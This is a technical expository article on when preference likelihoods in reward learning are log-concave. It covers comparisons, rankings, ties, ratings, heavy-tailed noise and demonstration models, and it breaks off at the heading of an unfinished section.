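# When log-concave preference likelihoods make reward inference stable

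## Reward learning, likelihoods and log-concavity

Reward learning is the inference of a reward function from human behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, higher for those a person wants more, and engineers can then train a machine to act in ways that score highly. In complex settings, people often cannot write down what they want from a system, but they can demonstrate it or choose between examples. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, attribute the growing interest in reward learning to the difficulty of writing down what people want.

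Most of the evidence comes from comparisons or demonstrations. In a comparison, a person sees two options and picks one. Developers of language models, for example, show labelers two responses to the same prompt, fit a reward function to their picks, and adjust the model toward responses that score well. In a demonstration, a person carries out a task, such as steering a robot arm, and each action counts as a choice among the actions available at that moment. The learner observes only these choices, not the reward, so it needs a formula that connects the two.

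### Linear rewards and the Bradley–Terry formula

The simplest reward function is linear, r = θ·φ. The features φ are a list of measurements of an option, such as the duration and price of a travel route, and the reward parameters θ are a list of unknown weights. The true weights are θ* and the inferred ones are θ̃. For language models, φ can be the internal representation that a trained network computes for a prompt and response, which in LLaMA 7B is a vector of 4,096 numbers (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

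The standard formula for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The link function here is the logistic function σ, which turns a reward difference into a choice probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. With a linear reward, the difference is θ·(φ(A) − φ(B)), so fitting the model is logistic regression on feature differences. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability, so comparisons give information only about reward differences.

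The usual model for demonstrations is Boltzmann choice, in which a person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two actions whose values equal their rewards, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Suppose that A exceeds B by one unit of a single feature, so that the reward difference is just θ. A person answers the question ten times and picks A nine times. If the answers are independent given θ, the probability of this record is the product of the ten separate probabilities:

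L(θ) = σ(θ)^9 · σ(−θ).

This is the likelihood L when treated as a function of θ with the answers held fixed. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that maximizes L. In the example, this estimate satisfies σ(θ) = 0.9, so θ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over θ that represents belief before any answers come in. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, the belief after the answers. The prior matters most when the answers are lopsided. If the person had picked A all ten times, L(θ) = σ(θ)^10 would keep rising as θ grows and have no finite maximum. Lester Ford proved the general condition in 1957 for models that give each item its own score, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. A unique finite maximum exists exactly when, for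 every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. When this condition fails, a suitable prior still gives the posterior a finite maximum by penalizing extreme values.

### Concave, log-concave and strongly log-concave

A function f is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph. In symbols, f(λa + (1−λ)b) ≥ λf(a) + (1−λ)f(b) for all a and b and every λ between 0 and 1. A positive function is log-concave if its logarithm is concave. A smooth positive function of one variable is log-concave if the second derivative of its logarithm is never positive. With several variables, this must hold along every direction.

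Strong log-concavity also requires the negative logarithm of the likelihood L(θ) to have curvature of at least some constant c > 0 at every point and in every direction. Equivalently, −log L(θ) − (c/2)‖θ‖² must be convex. For example, the bell curve exp(−θ²/2) is not concave, since its tails bend upward, but its logarithm −θ²/2 has second derivative −1 everywhere, so the bell curve is strongly log-concave with c = 1.

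The ten answers above give a log-likelihood with one peak, a hill that climbs to its summit at 2.20 and descends on both sides. Now suppose that someone mislaid the key to the data sheet, so that the nine picks may all have been for A or all for B, with equal probability. The likelihood becomes an average of two terms,

½ · σ(θ)^9 σ(−θ) + ½ · σ(−θ)^9 σ(θ),

and its graph has two peaks, near 2.20 and −2.20. In the valley between them, at θ = 0, the likelihood is about a twentieth of its height at the peaks. A line from one summit to the other passes over that valley, so the function is not log-concave. A hill-climbing algorithm will stop on whichever peak is nearer to its starting point. The posterior mean under a symmetric prior is no better, as it sits at zero, in the valley.

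Having a single peak is a weaker property than log-concavity, and the difference matters when inference multiplies likelihoods together. The function 1/(1 + (θ − 3)²) has one peak, at 3, and its mirror image has one at −3, but their product has two, near 2.83 and −2.83. A product of log-concave likelihoods cannot have two separate peaks, because it is itself log-concave.

### The curvature of a Bradley–Terry answer

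The first derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), and the second is −σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). The second derivative is negative for every x, so each Bradley–Terry answer has a log-concave likelihood. The second derivative of log σ(−x) is the same, so the curvature depends on the size of the reward difference and not on which option the person picked. It shrinks quickly as the difference grows.

| Reward difference x | σ(x) | Second derivative of log σ(x) | Answers needed to match the curvature of one answer at x = 0 |
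|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.105 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.0066 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.000045 | about 5,500 |

Since the curvature tends to zero, no single c > 0 bounds it from below on the whole line, so the likelihood is log-concave everywhere but strongly log-concave only on a bounded range. In their review *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, Saumard and Wellner (2014) reach the same conclusion about the logistic density, σ(x)(1 − σ(x)).

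If all reward differences stay between −M and M, the curvature is at least 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)). Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use a constant of this form in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They bound the length of every feature vector by L and the length of θ by B, and set M = LB for plain pairwise data. But two rewards of size up to LB can differ by as much as 2LB, so the safe value is M = 2LB, which they use when they split rankings into pairs.

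The exponential factor comes from saturation. When a person is nearly certain to prefer A, seeing them pick A again reveals almost nothing about whether the gap is 5 or 10. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that saturation worsens many earlier guarantees by a factor of up to about e^(2B), where B now bounds the rewards themselves. Their algorithm chooses which pairs to ask about as learning proceeds, which removes the exponential factor from the leading term of the guarantee. It improves the choice of questions without changing the flat stretches of σ, and a learner with a fixed dataset has no such choice.

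When the reward has several parameters, the log-likelihood of one answer is curved only along the difference between the two options' features and is flat in every perpendicular direction. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the options have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so no number of answers to that question will reveal the first weight. A dataset's curvature constant c is the smallest curvature of the average negative log-likelihood over the region in question. It therefore depends on whether reward differences stay moderate and whether the questions have coverage, meaning that they vary the features in every direction of θ.

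### Why products keep log-concavity and sums can lose it

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of concave functions is concave, so a thousand independent Bradley–Terry answers have a log-concave joint likelihood. Its curvature is the sum of the curvatures from the separate answers. Multiplying by a log-concave prior preserves log-concavity. Saumard and Wellner define a strongly log-concave function as a log-concave function times a Gaussian, so a Gaussian prior makes the posterior strongly log-concave on the entire space. In directions that no question covers, though, all of that curvature comes from the prior, so the posterior can look well determined there without any evidence from the answers.

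The logarithm of a sum does not split up in this way. In the mislaid key example, the sum of two log-concave likelihoods had two peaks. Sums arise whenever the learner averages over a hidden variable with a few distinct values, such as which group an annotator belongs to. Fang and colleagues describe such mixtures of Bradley–Terry models as notoriously hard to analyze, and say the methods for fitting them are mostly empirical because the objective is nonconcave.

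If a function is jointly log-concave in θ and a continuous hidden variable, integrating out the hidden variable leaves a log-concave function of θ. This is Prékopa's theorem, which Saumard and Wellner place at the center of the theory of log-concavity. The theorem doesn't cover the mislaid key example, because the hidden fact there has only two possible values.

### Three questions to keep apart

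Fitting a choice formula to human answers raises three largely independent questions: whether the likelihood is log-concave, whether it accurately describes how people choose, and whether any reward explains the choices.

Log-concavity is a property of the model used in fitting, including how the reward depends on θ, so we can check it before collecting any answers. It can guarantee a well-defined result even when the model is wrong. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, study models in which each item has a utility and a link function converts utility differences into probabilities. They allow almost any true probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1. If the link function is strongly log-concave on the relevant range and the comparisons connect all the items, exactly one set of utilities with a fixed sum fits best.

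Accuracy concerns the true choice rule, the way a person's answers really depend on their reward. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they agree. For a yes-or-no choice with true probability p and assumed probability q it is

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the KL divergence is about 0.037. Swapping p and q gives 0.044, so the order matters. Hong and colleagues use this divergence to measure the error in a human model, and under further assumptions it also bounds the resulting error in the reward.

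The same quantity describes what a wrong model converges to. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected Bradley–Terry training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones. With unlimited data, fitting therefore yields the best-fitting parameter, the θ whose predictions come closest to the true probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so if the model is wrong, two teams that question the same people about different mixes of pairs can learn different rewards.

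A model can fit a person's choices closely and still infer the wrong rewards. Suppose a person is noisier than the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and prefers one option to another with probability σ(r/2), where r is the true difference in reward. The model will match every choice probability exactly, but it will infer reward differences that are half their true size.

Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition for some reward to explain the choice probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model: each option must have a positive score such that the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their scores. If people prefer A to B at odds of 4 to 1, and B to C at 4 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. If the real figure is 90%, no reward reproduces the data under the logistic link, although one might under a link function that levels off sooner.

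Cycles are a worse problem because changing the link function cannot fix them. If three labelers rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each labeler is consistent, but a two-thirds majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward can represent majority preferences if and only if there are no such cycles, called Condorcet cycles. It also shows that when three or more labelers draw their rankings at random from a broad class of distributions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. One cycle among very many responses may matter little in practice. The theorem rules out a perfect representation when a cycle exists, but it doesn't establish how bad the best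 approximation is.

When the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to the three labelers, with each pair compared equally often, the likelihood is log-concave and the best-fitting parameter is unique once the sum of the rewards is fixed. But the fitted model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, where the true split is two to one. The fitting procedure gives no warning of this failure, so one has to compare the fitted probabilities with the observed ones to detect it. Makur and Singh develop a formal test that does this for any given link function. With k comparisons for every pair among n items, the smallest average departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk).

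## Comparisons, rankings and ratings that give log-concave likelihoods

Differentiating twice shows that a Bradley–Terry answer has a log-concave likelihood. Many other kinds of answer have likelihoods with no formula simple enough to differentiate twice. If the noise in people's judgments is normally distributed, the probability of a ranking of four responses is a multiple integral with no closed form. A geometric argument covers most of these cases. It depends only on the shapes of the noise distribution and the set of judgments that lead to the answer.

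### From noisy utilities to answers

The argument applies to random utility models, which go back to Louis Thurstone's work in 1927. In these models, each option i has a mean utility μ_i, which here is its reward. A person considering the option experiences a noisy utility U_i = μ_i + ε_i, where ε_i is random, and bases their answer on the noisy utilities.

Each possible answer then corresponds to a set C of noisy utilities. With two options, put U_A on the horizontal axis and U_B on the vertical one. The person picks A whenever the point (U_A, U_B) falls below the diagonal, so C is the half-plane below the diagonal. If g is the density of the noise, the likelihood of the answer is

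L(μ) = ∫_C g(u − μ) du.

The set C stays fixed, and a change in the rewards slides the cloud of noise across it.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Half-planes and strips are convex, while rings and pairs of separate regions are not. If the noise density g is log-concave and the set C is convex, the likelihood L is log-concave in the mean utilities μ. If rewards are linear in θ, L is also log-concave in θ.

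### Proof of the rule

Write the integrand as g(u − μ) multiplied by an indicator, a function equal to 1 when u lies in C and 0 otherwise.

1. The difference u − μ is linear in u and μ, so g(u − μ) is log-concave in the two jointly.
2. The indicator of a convex set is log-concave, with the logarithm of zero counted as minus infinity. If two points lie in C, so does every point between them, and the indicator never dips from 1 to 0 and back.
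3. The product of these two log-concave functions is log-concave in (u, μ).
4. By Prékopa's theorem, integrating out u leaves a log-concave function of μ.
5. If μ = (θ·φ(1), θ·φ(2), …), a straight line in θ maps to a straight line in μ, so L is log-concave along every line in θ as well.

Only step 4 is hard. Its theorem came out of operations research. Prékopa's *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming* studies planning problems in which several random constraints must hold at the same time with a prescribed probability, and where concavity makes the optimization manageable. His follow-up, *On logarithmic concave measures and functions*, derives the version used in step 4 from an integral inequality, extended from one dimension to many by induction.

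There is a shorter proof when the hidden variable y is a single number. Let f(x, y) be jointly log-concave, and let x₃ = λx₁ + (1−λ)x₂ be a point between x₁ and x₂. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the functions of y given by f(x₁, y), f(x₂, y) and f(x₃, y), and let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the areas under them. We want to show that F₃ ≥ F₁^λ · F₂^(1−λ).

For each fraction t between 0 and 1, let y₁(t) be the point with a fraction t of the area under f₁ to its left, and define y₂(t) in the same way for f₂. As t increases, y₁ moves at speed F₁/f₁(y₁) and y₂ at speed F₂/f₂(y₂). The point y₃ = λy₁ + (1−λ)y₂ moves at the weighted average of these speeds, which is at least their weighted geometric mean, (F₁/f₁)^λ · (F₂/f₂)^(1−λ). By joint log-concavity, the height of f₃ at y₃ is at least f₁^λ · f₂^(1−λ). When we multiply this height by the speed, the f₁ and f₂ terms cancel, so the product is at least F₁^λ · F₂^(1−λ)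 for every t. Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives the result. Several hidden variables can be integrated out one at a time.

The proof doesn't require the noise to be independent across options or equally large for each, so correlated normal noise qualifies. But the rule assumes that the scale of the noise is known. If the learner also estimates a scale β, a Bradley–Terry answer has likelihood σ(βθ), which is not jointly log-concave in β and θ. Along the line β = θ = t, for example, log σ(t²) curves upward for t between 0 and about 0.86. If the whole dataset shares a single scale, the learner can avoid this problem by estimating the product βθ instead. The section on annotators covers the problem of unknown scales that differ from person to person.

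The same argument does not establish strong log-concavity. Saumard and Wellner also review how integration preserves this property, but the function in step 1 is not strongly log-concave, because g(u − μ) does not change when u and μ shift by the same amount. Even with normal noise, whose density is strongly log-concave, the likelihood of an answer flattens out once the reward difference strongly favors it.

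### Choosing one option

For a choice between two options, the likelihood of "A" is F(μ_A − μ_B), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference ε_B − ε_A. The likelihood of "B" is 1 − F(μ_A − μ_B). Thurstone's model uses normal noise, so F is the normal distribution function Φ, which has no closed form. Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, note that checking the log-concavity of Φ directly is difficult, whereas the logarithm of the normal density is a concave quadratic. They prove that if a smooth density is log-concave, so are F and 1 − F, which makes the likelihoods of both answers log-concave. The converse is false, since the lognormal distribution has a log-concave F but not a log-concave density, so the rule is slightly stronger than pairwise choice requires.

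Bradley–Terry answers arise from Gumbel noise because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables has the logistic distribution. The Gumbel density, exp(−x − e^(−x)), is log-concave because its logarithm has second derivative −e^(−x).

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone likelihoods are both log-concave, but a mistaken answer can move a Thurstone estimate much further. In the Bradley–Terry model, the slope of the log-likelihood never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of one unexpected answer on the estimate. In Thurstone's model, with the noise difference scaled to a standard deviation of 1, an answer that goes against a reward difference of 5 has a slope of about 5.2 and a curvature of about 0.97, compared with a curvature of 0.0066 under Bradley–Terry.

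When a person picks A as the best of k options, C is the set where U_A exceeds each of the other noisy utilities. Each of these conditions defines a half-space, so C is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. If the noise is independent and Gumbel, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann model. Demonstrations need separate treatment because they involve a sequence of such choices, and the values in them need not be linear in θ.

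### Full rankings

A ranking of m items corresponds to a chain of inequalities among the noisy utilities, each of which again defines a half-space. In *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012) proved that if the noise on every item has a fixed shape and a log-concave density, the log-likelihood of any collection of independent rankings is concave in the mean utilities. The noise distribution can differ between items, for example normal with a different known variance for each. Their proof uses another form of Prékopa's result, about the probability that several concave functions of the parameters and the noise are all nonnegative. For a ranking, these functions are the utility gaps between items adjacent in the ranking.

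With Gumbel noise, the ranking probability has a closed form, given by the Plackett–Luce model. In this model, a person picks the top item by Boltzmann choice from all the items, then picks the next from those left in the same way, and so on. If items A, B and C have strengths e^μ of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of the ranking A-B-C is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38.

The Plackett–Luce model also has a direct proof of log-concavity that avoids integrals. The log-probability of a ranking is the sum, over places, of

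μ_chosen − log Σ e^(μ_j),

where the inner sum runs over the items still available. The first term is linear. The second is minus a log-sum-exp function, and log-sum-exp is convex. To see this, move the utilities in a direction v, so that μ_j becomes μ_j + t·v_j, and differentiate twice with respect to t. At t = 0 the result is

Σ p_j v_j² − (Σ p_j v_j)²,

where p_j is the model's probability of choosing item j. This expression is the variance of v_j under the choice probabilities, and a variance cannot be negative. Each stage of the ranking therefore contributes a concave term.

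The curvature of a best-of-k answer in any direction w of θ is the variance of w·φ(j) across the options, weighted by their choice probabilities. Coverage and saturation therefore matter as they do for pairs. For two options, this variance is the Bradley–Terry curvature multiplied by the squared difference in w·φ.

Most other noise shapes give no closed-form likelihood, so Azari Soufiani and colleagues fit them with a Monte Carlo version of expectation-maximization. The algorithm samples noisy utilities consistent with the observed rankings, re-estimates the means from the samples, and repeats. Because the log-likelihood is concave, the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, provided the sampling is accurate enough. On an election dataset and a dataset of sushi rankings, they found that normal noise fitted better than Plackett–Luce once there was a moderate amount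 of data, including on predictive log-likelihood. A learner can therefore choose the noise shape that fits best and still have a log-concave likelihood.

As with pairs, concavity alone does not guarantee a finite or unique maximum. Azari Soufiani and colleagues fix one item's utility at zero and show that the set of maxima is bounded exactly when the rankings meet Ford's condition from the previous section. For the maximum to be unique, the log-likelihood must be strictly concave. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, prove that integration preserves strict log-concavity and apply this to likelihoods built from the pairs in each ranking. With strictly log-concave noise, such a likelihood is strictly log-concave exactly when the comparisons link all the items, regardless of which item won each comparison.

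Rankings are often split into pairs because pairs take little compute to process, but this can make the inference stable and wrong, even when the noise model is right. Suppose items A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, and we keep only the comparisons between neighbors in each ranking. A and C are not neighbors in A-B-C, the most common ranking, so the selected pairs understate how often A beats C. The likelihood still has a single peak, but with unlimited data the fitted odds of A over C are about 2.9 to 1, while the true odds are 4 to 1.

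Zhao and Xia identify which selections avoid this bias. Under Plackett–Luce, with each pair of items weighted equally in both directions, an item compared with one lower-ranked item must be compared with all lower-ranked items, with the same weight. Under normal noise, every pair of positions must have equal weight. Keeping all the pairs satisfies both conditions. But the pairs within one ranking are not independent, so multiplying their likelihoods as if they were can make the posterior too narrow.

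### Unordered top sets and partial orders

People often reveal less than a full ranking, such as their three favorites out of ten in no particular order. The probability of this answer is a sum over every ranking that agrees with it. Khetan and Oh (2016) show in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* that this sum is log-concave under the Plackett–Luce model, though they note that sums of log-concave functions can have several peaks in general. Their proof considers the lowest noisy utility in the top group minus the highest in the bottom group. This gap is a concave function of the utilities, and the person gives this answer when the gap is positive. The argument works for any independent noise with a log-concave density.

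Every item in the top group must beat every item in the bottom group, and each of these requirements defines a half-space. If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the answer "A and B are the top two" combines the rankings A-B-C and B-A-C, with a total probability of about 0.61. The regions for these two rankings lie on either side of the boundary U_A = U_B and together form one convex region. By contrast, "B is in the middle" combines A-B-C with C-B-A, and the union of their regions is not convex because other rankings lie between them. The mislaid key example in the previous section failed for the same reason, since nine picks for A and nine picks for B correspond to widely separated regions.

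The same reasoning applies to any partial order, which is a consistent list of statements that one item ranks above another. For example, a person who gives two films two stars and a third film one star has ranked the first two above the third, but hasn't ranked the first two against each other. The likelihood is log-concave for every such list, but computing it may be impractical because the number of full rankings that agree with the list can grow faster than exponentially. Khetan and Oh therefore divide each answer into ordered groups and use only the groups with at most M items, where M is chosen in advance. A group of M items needs M! terms, so a larger M improves accuracy but takes more computing time.

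Estimates can lose little accuracy when the order within a group is unknown. Khetan and Oh took 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi and hid the order within the top m and within the rest. For m up to 6, their estimates were as accurate as those of a method that used the order within the top group.

The set also depends on what a partial answer means. Azari Soufiani and colleagues treat items missing from a person's list as worse than every item on it. If the person merely stopped reading, the likelihood is still log-concave, but it assumes a comparison the person never made.

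### Ties and ratings

Suppose a person reports a tie whenever two noisy utilities differ by no more than a threshold δ. The set is then a strip around the diagonal, −δ ≤ U_A − U_B ≤ δ, and a strip is convex. With Gumbel noise this is the Rao–Kupper model of 1967. If x is the reward difference, a win for A has probability σ(x − δ), and a tie has probability

σ(x + δ) − σ(x − δ) = (1 − e^(−2δ)) · σ(δ + x) · σ(δ − x).

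The right-hand side is a constant times two Bradley–Terry factors, one increasing in x and the other decreasing, so the likelihood peaks at x = 0. There, the log-likelihood of a tie has exactly twice the curvature of that of a win, whatever the value of δ. Discarding ties therefore loses some of the best evidence about closely matched options.

Fang and colleagues place the Rao–Kupper model in a general class of pairwise models alongside Roger Davidson's 1970 model, in which a tie has probability ν/(e^(x/2) + e^(−x/2) + ν) for some constant ν > 0. Davidson's formula is log-concave by the log-sum-exp argument, even though it does not come from a strip of small utility differences. A convex set is sufficient for log-concavity but not necessary.

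To rate an option, a person compares its noisy utility U with a series of cutoffs t₁ < t₂ < … and gives rating k when U lies between t_(k−1) and t_k. An interval is convex, so a log-concave noise density gives a log-concave likelihood, F(t_k − μ) − F(t_(k−1) − μ). John Pratt and Jim Burridge each published a proof of concavity for models of this kind in 1981. The same reasoning applies to graded comparisons such as "slightly better" and "much better", which divide the utility difference into intervals.

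Ratings need the noise density to be log-concave, whereas pairwise choices need only F and 1 − F to be. A narrow rating category has a probability close to its width times the noise density, so any bumps or convex tails in that density also appear in the likelihood.

The learner rarely knows the cutoffs, but it can estimate them along with θ. The proof still works when the cutoffs are parameters because the condition t_(k−1) < u ≤ t_k defines a convex set in the utility and the cutoffs jointly. The tie threshold δ can also be a parameter, for the same reason. Each rater can have their own cutoffs, to allow for raters who give high marks more or less readily.

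### Answers that leave out the direction

The rule fails when a person reports that two options "clearly differ" and nobody records which one was better. The set is then the region outside the strip, where |U_A − U_B| > δ, and it consists of two separate half-planes. With Gumbel noise, the likelihood is σ(x − δ) + σ(−x − δ), which is lowest at x = 0 and rises toward 1 on either side.

Suppose δ = 2 and a person judges the same pair ten times, reporting a clear difference seven times and a tie three times. The likelihood has two peaks, near x = 2.81 and x = −2.81, and its value at x = 0 is less than 1% of its value at the peaks. More such answers sharpen both peaks without showing which is right. Recording which item is better solves the problem, because "A is clearly better" and "B is clearly better" each correspond to a single half-plane.

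Negative answers cause a similar problem. If a person says only that A is not the best of three options, then at least one of B and C beat it. Under Boltzmann choice with μ_A = 2 and μ_B = μ_C = 0, this answer has probability 0.21. The probability rises to 0.50 if μ_B increases to 2 and μ_C falls to −2, or if B and C swap those values. The original point is midway between these two points but has a lower likelihood than either, so the likelihood is not even single-peaked. With only two options, "not A" means "B", so the problem does not arise.

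A different noise distribution cannot make either likelihood log-concave, because both approach 1 in two opposite directions. A log-concave function that does so must equal 1 everywhere in between.

### Noise with heavy tails

The rule can also fail when the set is convex but the noise is not log-concave. The Cauchy density, 1/(π(1 + x²)), is bell-shaped like the normal but falls so slowly that very large errors remain plausible. The second derivative of its logarithm is 2(x² − 1)/(1 + x²)², which is positive whenever |x| > 1, so the density is not log-concave. Azari Soufiani and colleagues list Cauchy noise in their introduction among the cases their results cover, but it does not meet the condition of their concavity theorem.

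Pairwise choice has a weaker requirement, but it fails too. If the noise difference has a standard Cauchy distribution, then F(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, and log F is convex for every x below about −0.43. The log-likelihood is therefore convex wherever the model gives the observed answer a probability below about 37%, which includes even mildly surprising answers.

For example, suppose a person compares an option of unknown reward θ with two benchmarks whose rewards are known to be 10 and −10. They say the option beats the benchmark at 10 but loses to the one at −10, so at least one answer must be far off.

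- Under standard Cauchy noise, the likelihood has peaks near 12.7 and −12.7, each about twelve times as high as the value at 0. Each peak accepts one answer and treats the other as a large error.
- Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is a single broad plateau centered on 0, and the likelihood is still half as high at 10 and −10.
- Under Thurstone's model, with the noise difference scaled to a standard deviation of 1, there is a sharp peak at 0, and the likelihood falls by almost two-thirds within one unit.

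The Cauchy result is arguably the most sensible, since a person who contradicts themselves this badly has probably misread a question. Log-concave noise forces a compromise that neither answer supports. Careless answers raise the same choice between resisting gross errors and guaranteeing a single peak.

More data does not always remove the extra peaks. Reeds (1985), in *Asymptotic Number of Roots of Cauchy Location Likelihood Equations*, studied the simpler problem of estimating the center of a Cauchy distribution from direct measurements. As the sample grows, the distribution of the number of local maxima other than the global one approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1/π, so about 27% of large samples have at least one extra peak. This figure does not apply to comparisons, which carry less information than direct measurements.

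The table applies the rule to each format. "Log-concave density" refers to the joint density of the noise. The results apply to θ when rewards are linear in θ.

| Format | Set of noisy utilities | Convex? | Noise condition | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between A and B | U_A > U_B | Yes | F and 1 − F log-concave; a log-concave density is enough | Log-concave |
| Best of k | U_A above every other utility | Yes | Log-concave density | Log-concave |
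| Full ranking | A chain of inequalities | Yes | Log-concave density | Log-concave |
| Unordered top set | Every top item above every bottom item | Yes | Log-concave density | Log-concave |
| Tie | Difference within δ | Yes | Log-concave density | Log-concave, also with δ unknown |
| Ordered rating | U between two cutoffs | Yes | Log-concave density | Log-concave, also with cutoffs unknown |
| "Clearly differ", direction unrecorded | Difference beyond δ either way | No | None is sufficient | Not log-concave |
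| "Not A", from three or more options | Some other utility above U_A | No | None is sufficient | Not log-concave |
| Choice between A and B with Cauchy noise | U_A > U_B | Yes | Fails | Not log-concave |

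## Demonstrations, indirect evidence and neural-network rewards

The results for comparisons, rankings and ratings carry over to θ when the utility of each option is linear in θ. A demonstration may not meet this condition, because the value of an early action depends on what the person plans to do afterward, and those plans also depend on θ. Whether a demonstration has a log-concave likelihood depends on how much of it the learner sees, how much depends on chance, and how the model calculates the value of future steps.

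### Choosing a whole trajectory

A trajectory ξ is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as every turn on a drive from home to work. With a linear reward, its total reward is θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) adds up the features of all its steps. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a single Boltzmann choice among all the trajectories the person could have carried out. Its log-likelihood is

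log P(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) − log Σ exp(θ·Φ(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over every available trajectory ξ′. This is a linear term minus a log-sum-exp, as in the Plackett–Luce model, so it is concave.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced this model in 2008 as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual name for reward learning from demonstrations. The fitted model has the highest entropy of all distributions over trajectories with the same average features as the demonstrations, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. Rawat and Rust report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that when Ziebart's group applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out test routes.

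Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, reject the whole-trajectory model when the environment involves chance, because people then choose their actions but not the outcomes. A person can choose to buy a lottery ticket, for example, but not to win. Multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events keeps the likelihood log-concave, but it doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a ticket pays 10 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, and the alternative is a sure reward of 5. A person who makes a Boltzmann choice between the expected rewards, 0.1 and 5, buys the ticket less than 1% of the time. The trajectory model predicts about 60%, because the factor e^10 for winning outweighs its small probability. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that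 the model implies this kind of risk-seeking behavior.

### Choosing one action at a time

The alternative is to model each action as a separate Boltzmann choice, given the current state. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, including what follows, and let V(s) be the value of being in state s. In the maximum causal entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010,

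Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions a,

log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The log-sum-exp is a soft maximum and is close to the largest Q when one action is clearly best. Rawat and Rust explain that economists had already derived the same formulas from a random utility model that adds Gumbel noise to every action at every step.

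Both Q and V are convex in θ, which we can show by working backward from the final step. At that step, Q is the reward, which is linear, and V is a log-sum-exp of linear functions, which is convex. At each earlier step, Q is a linear reward plus an average of convex functions, so Q is convex, and so is V, the log-sum-exp of these Q values. The log-probability of an action is Q − V, a difference of two convex functions, which need not be convex or concave. It is certain to be concave only at the final step, where Q is linear.

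Hong and colleagues explain that log-concavity would require that once a rising parameter θ has made an action less attractive, a further rise does not make it attractive again. They give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. A person stands in the center of a 3 × 3 grid with no chance events and no discounting. Going up is worth max(θ, 10 − θ), as if it led to two destinations, one worth θ and the other 10 − θ. Going up is the best action when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

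To reduce the problem to two options, suppose the alternative to "up" has value 6. The log-probability of "up" is then log σ(max(θ, 10 − θ) − 6).

| θ | Value of "up" | Probability of "up" | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.27 | −1.31 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

A concave function could not be lower at 5 than at both 0 and 10. The person who goes up must care a good deal about one of the two destinations, but the learner can't tell which. Replacing the maximum with the soft maximum, log(e^θ + e^(10−θ)), raises the value at 5 only to −0.86, which is still lower than the values at 0 and 10.

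### When the value terms cancel

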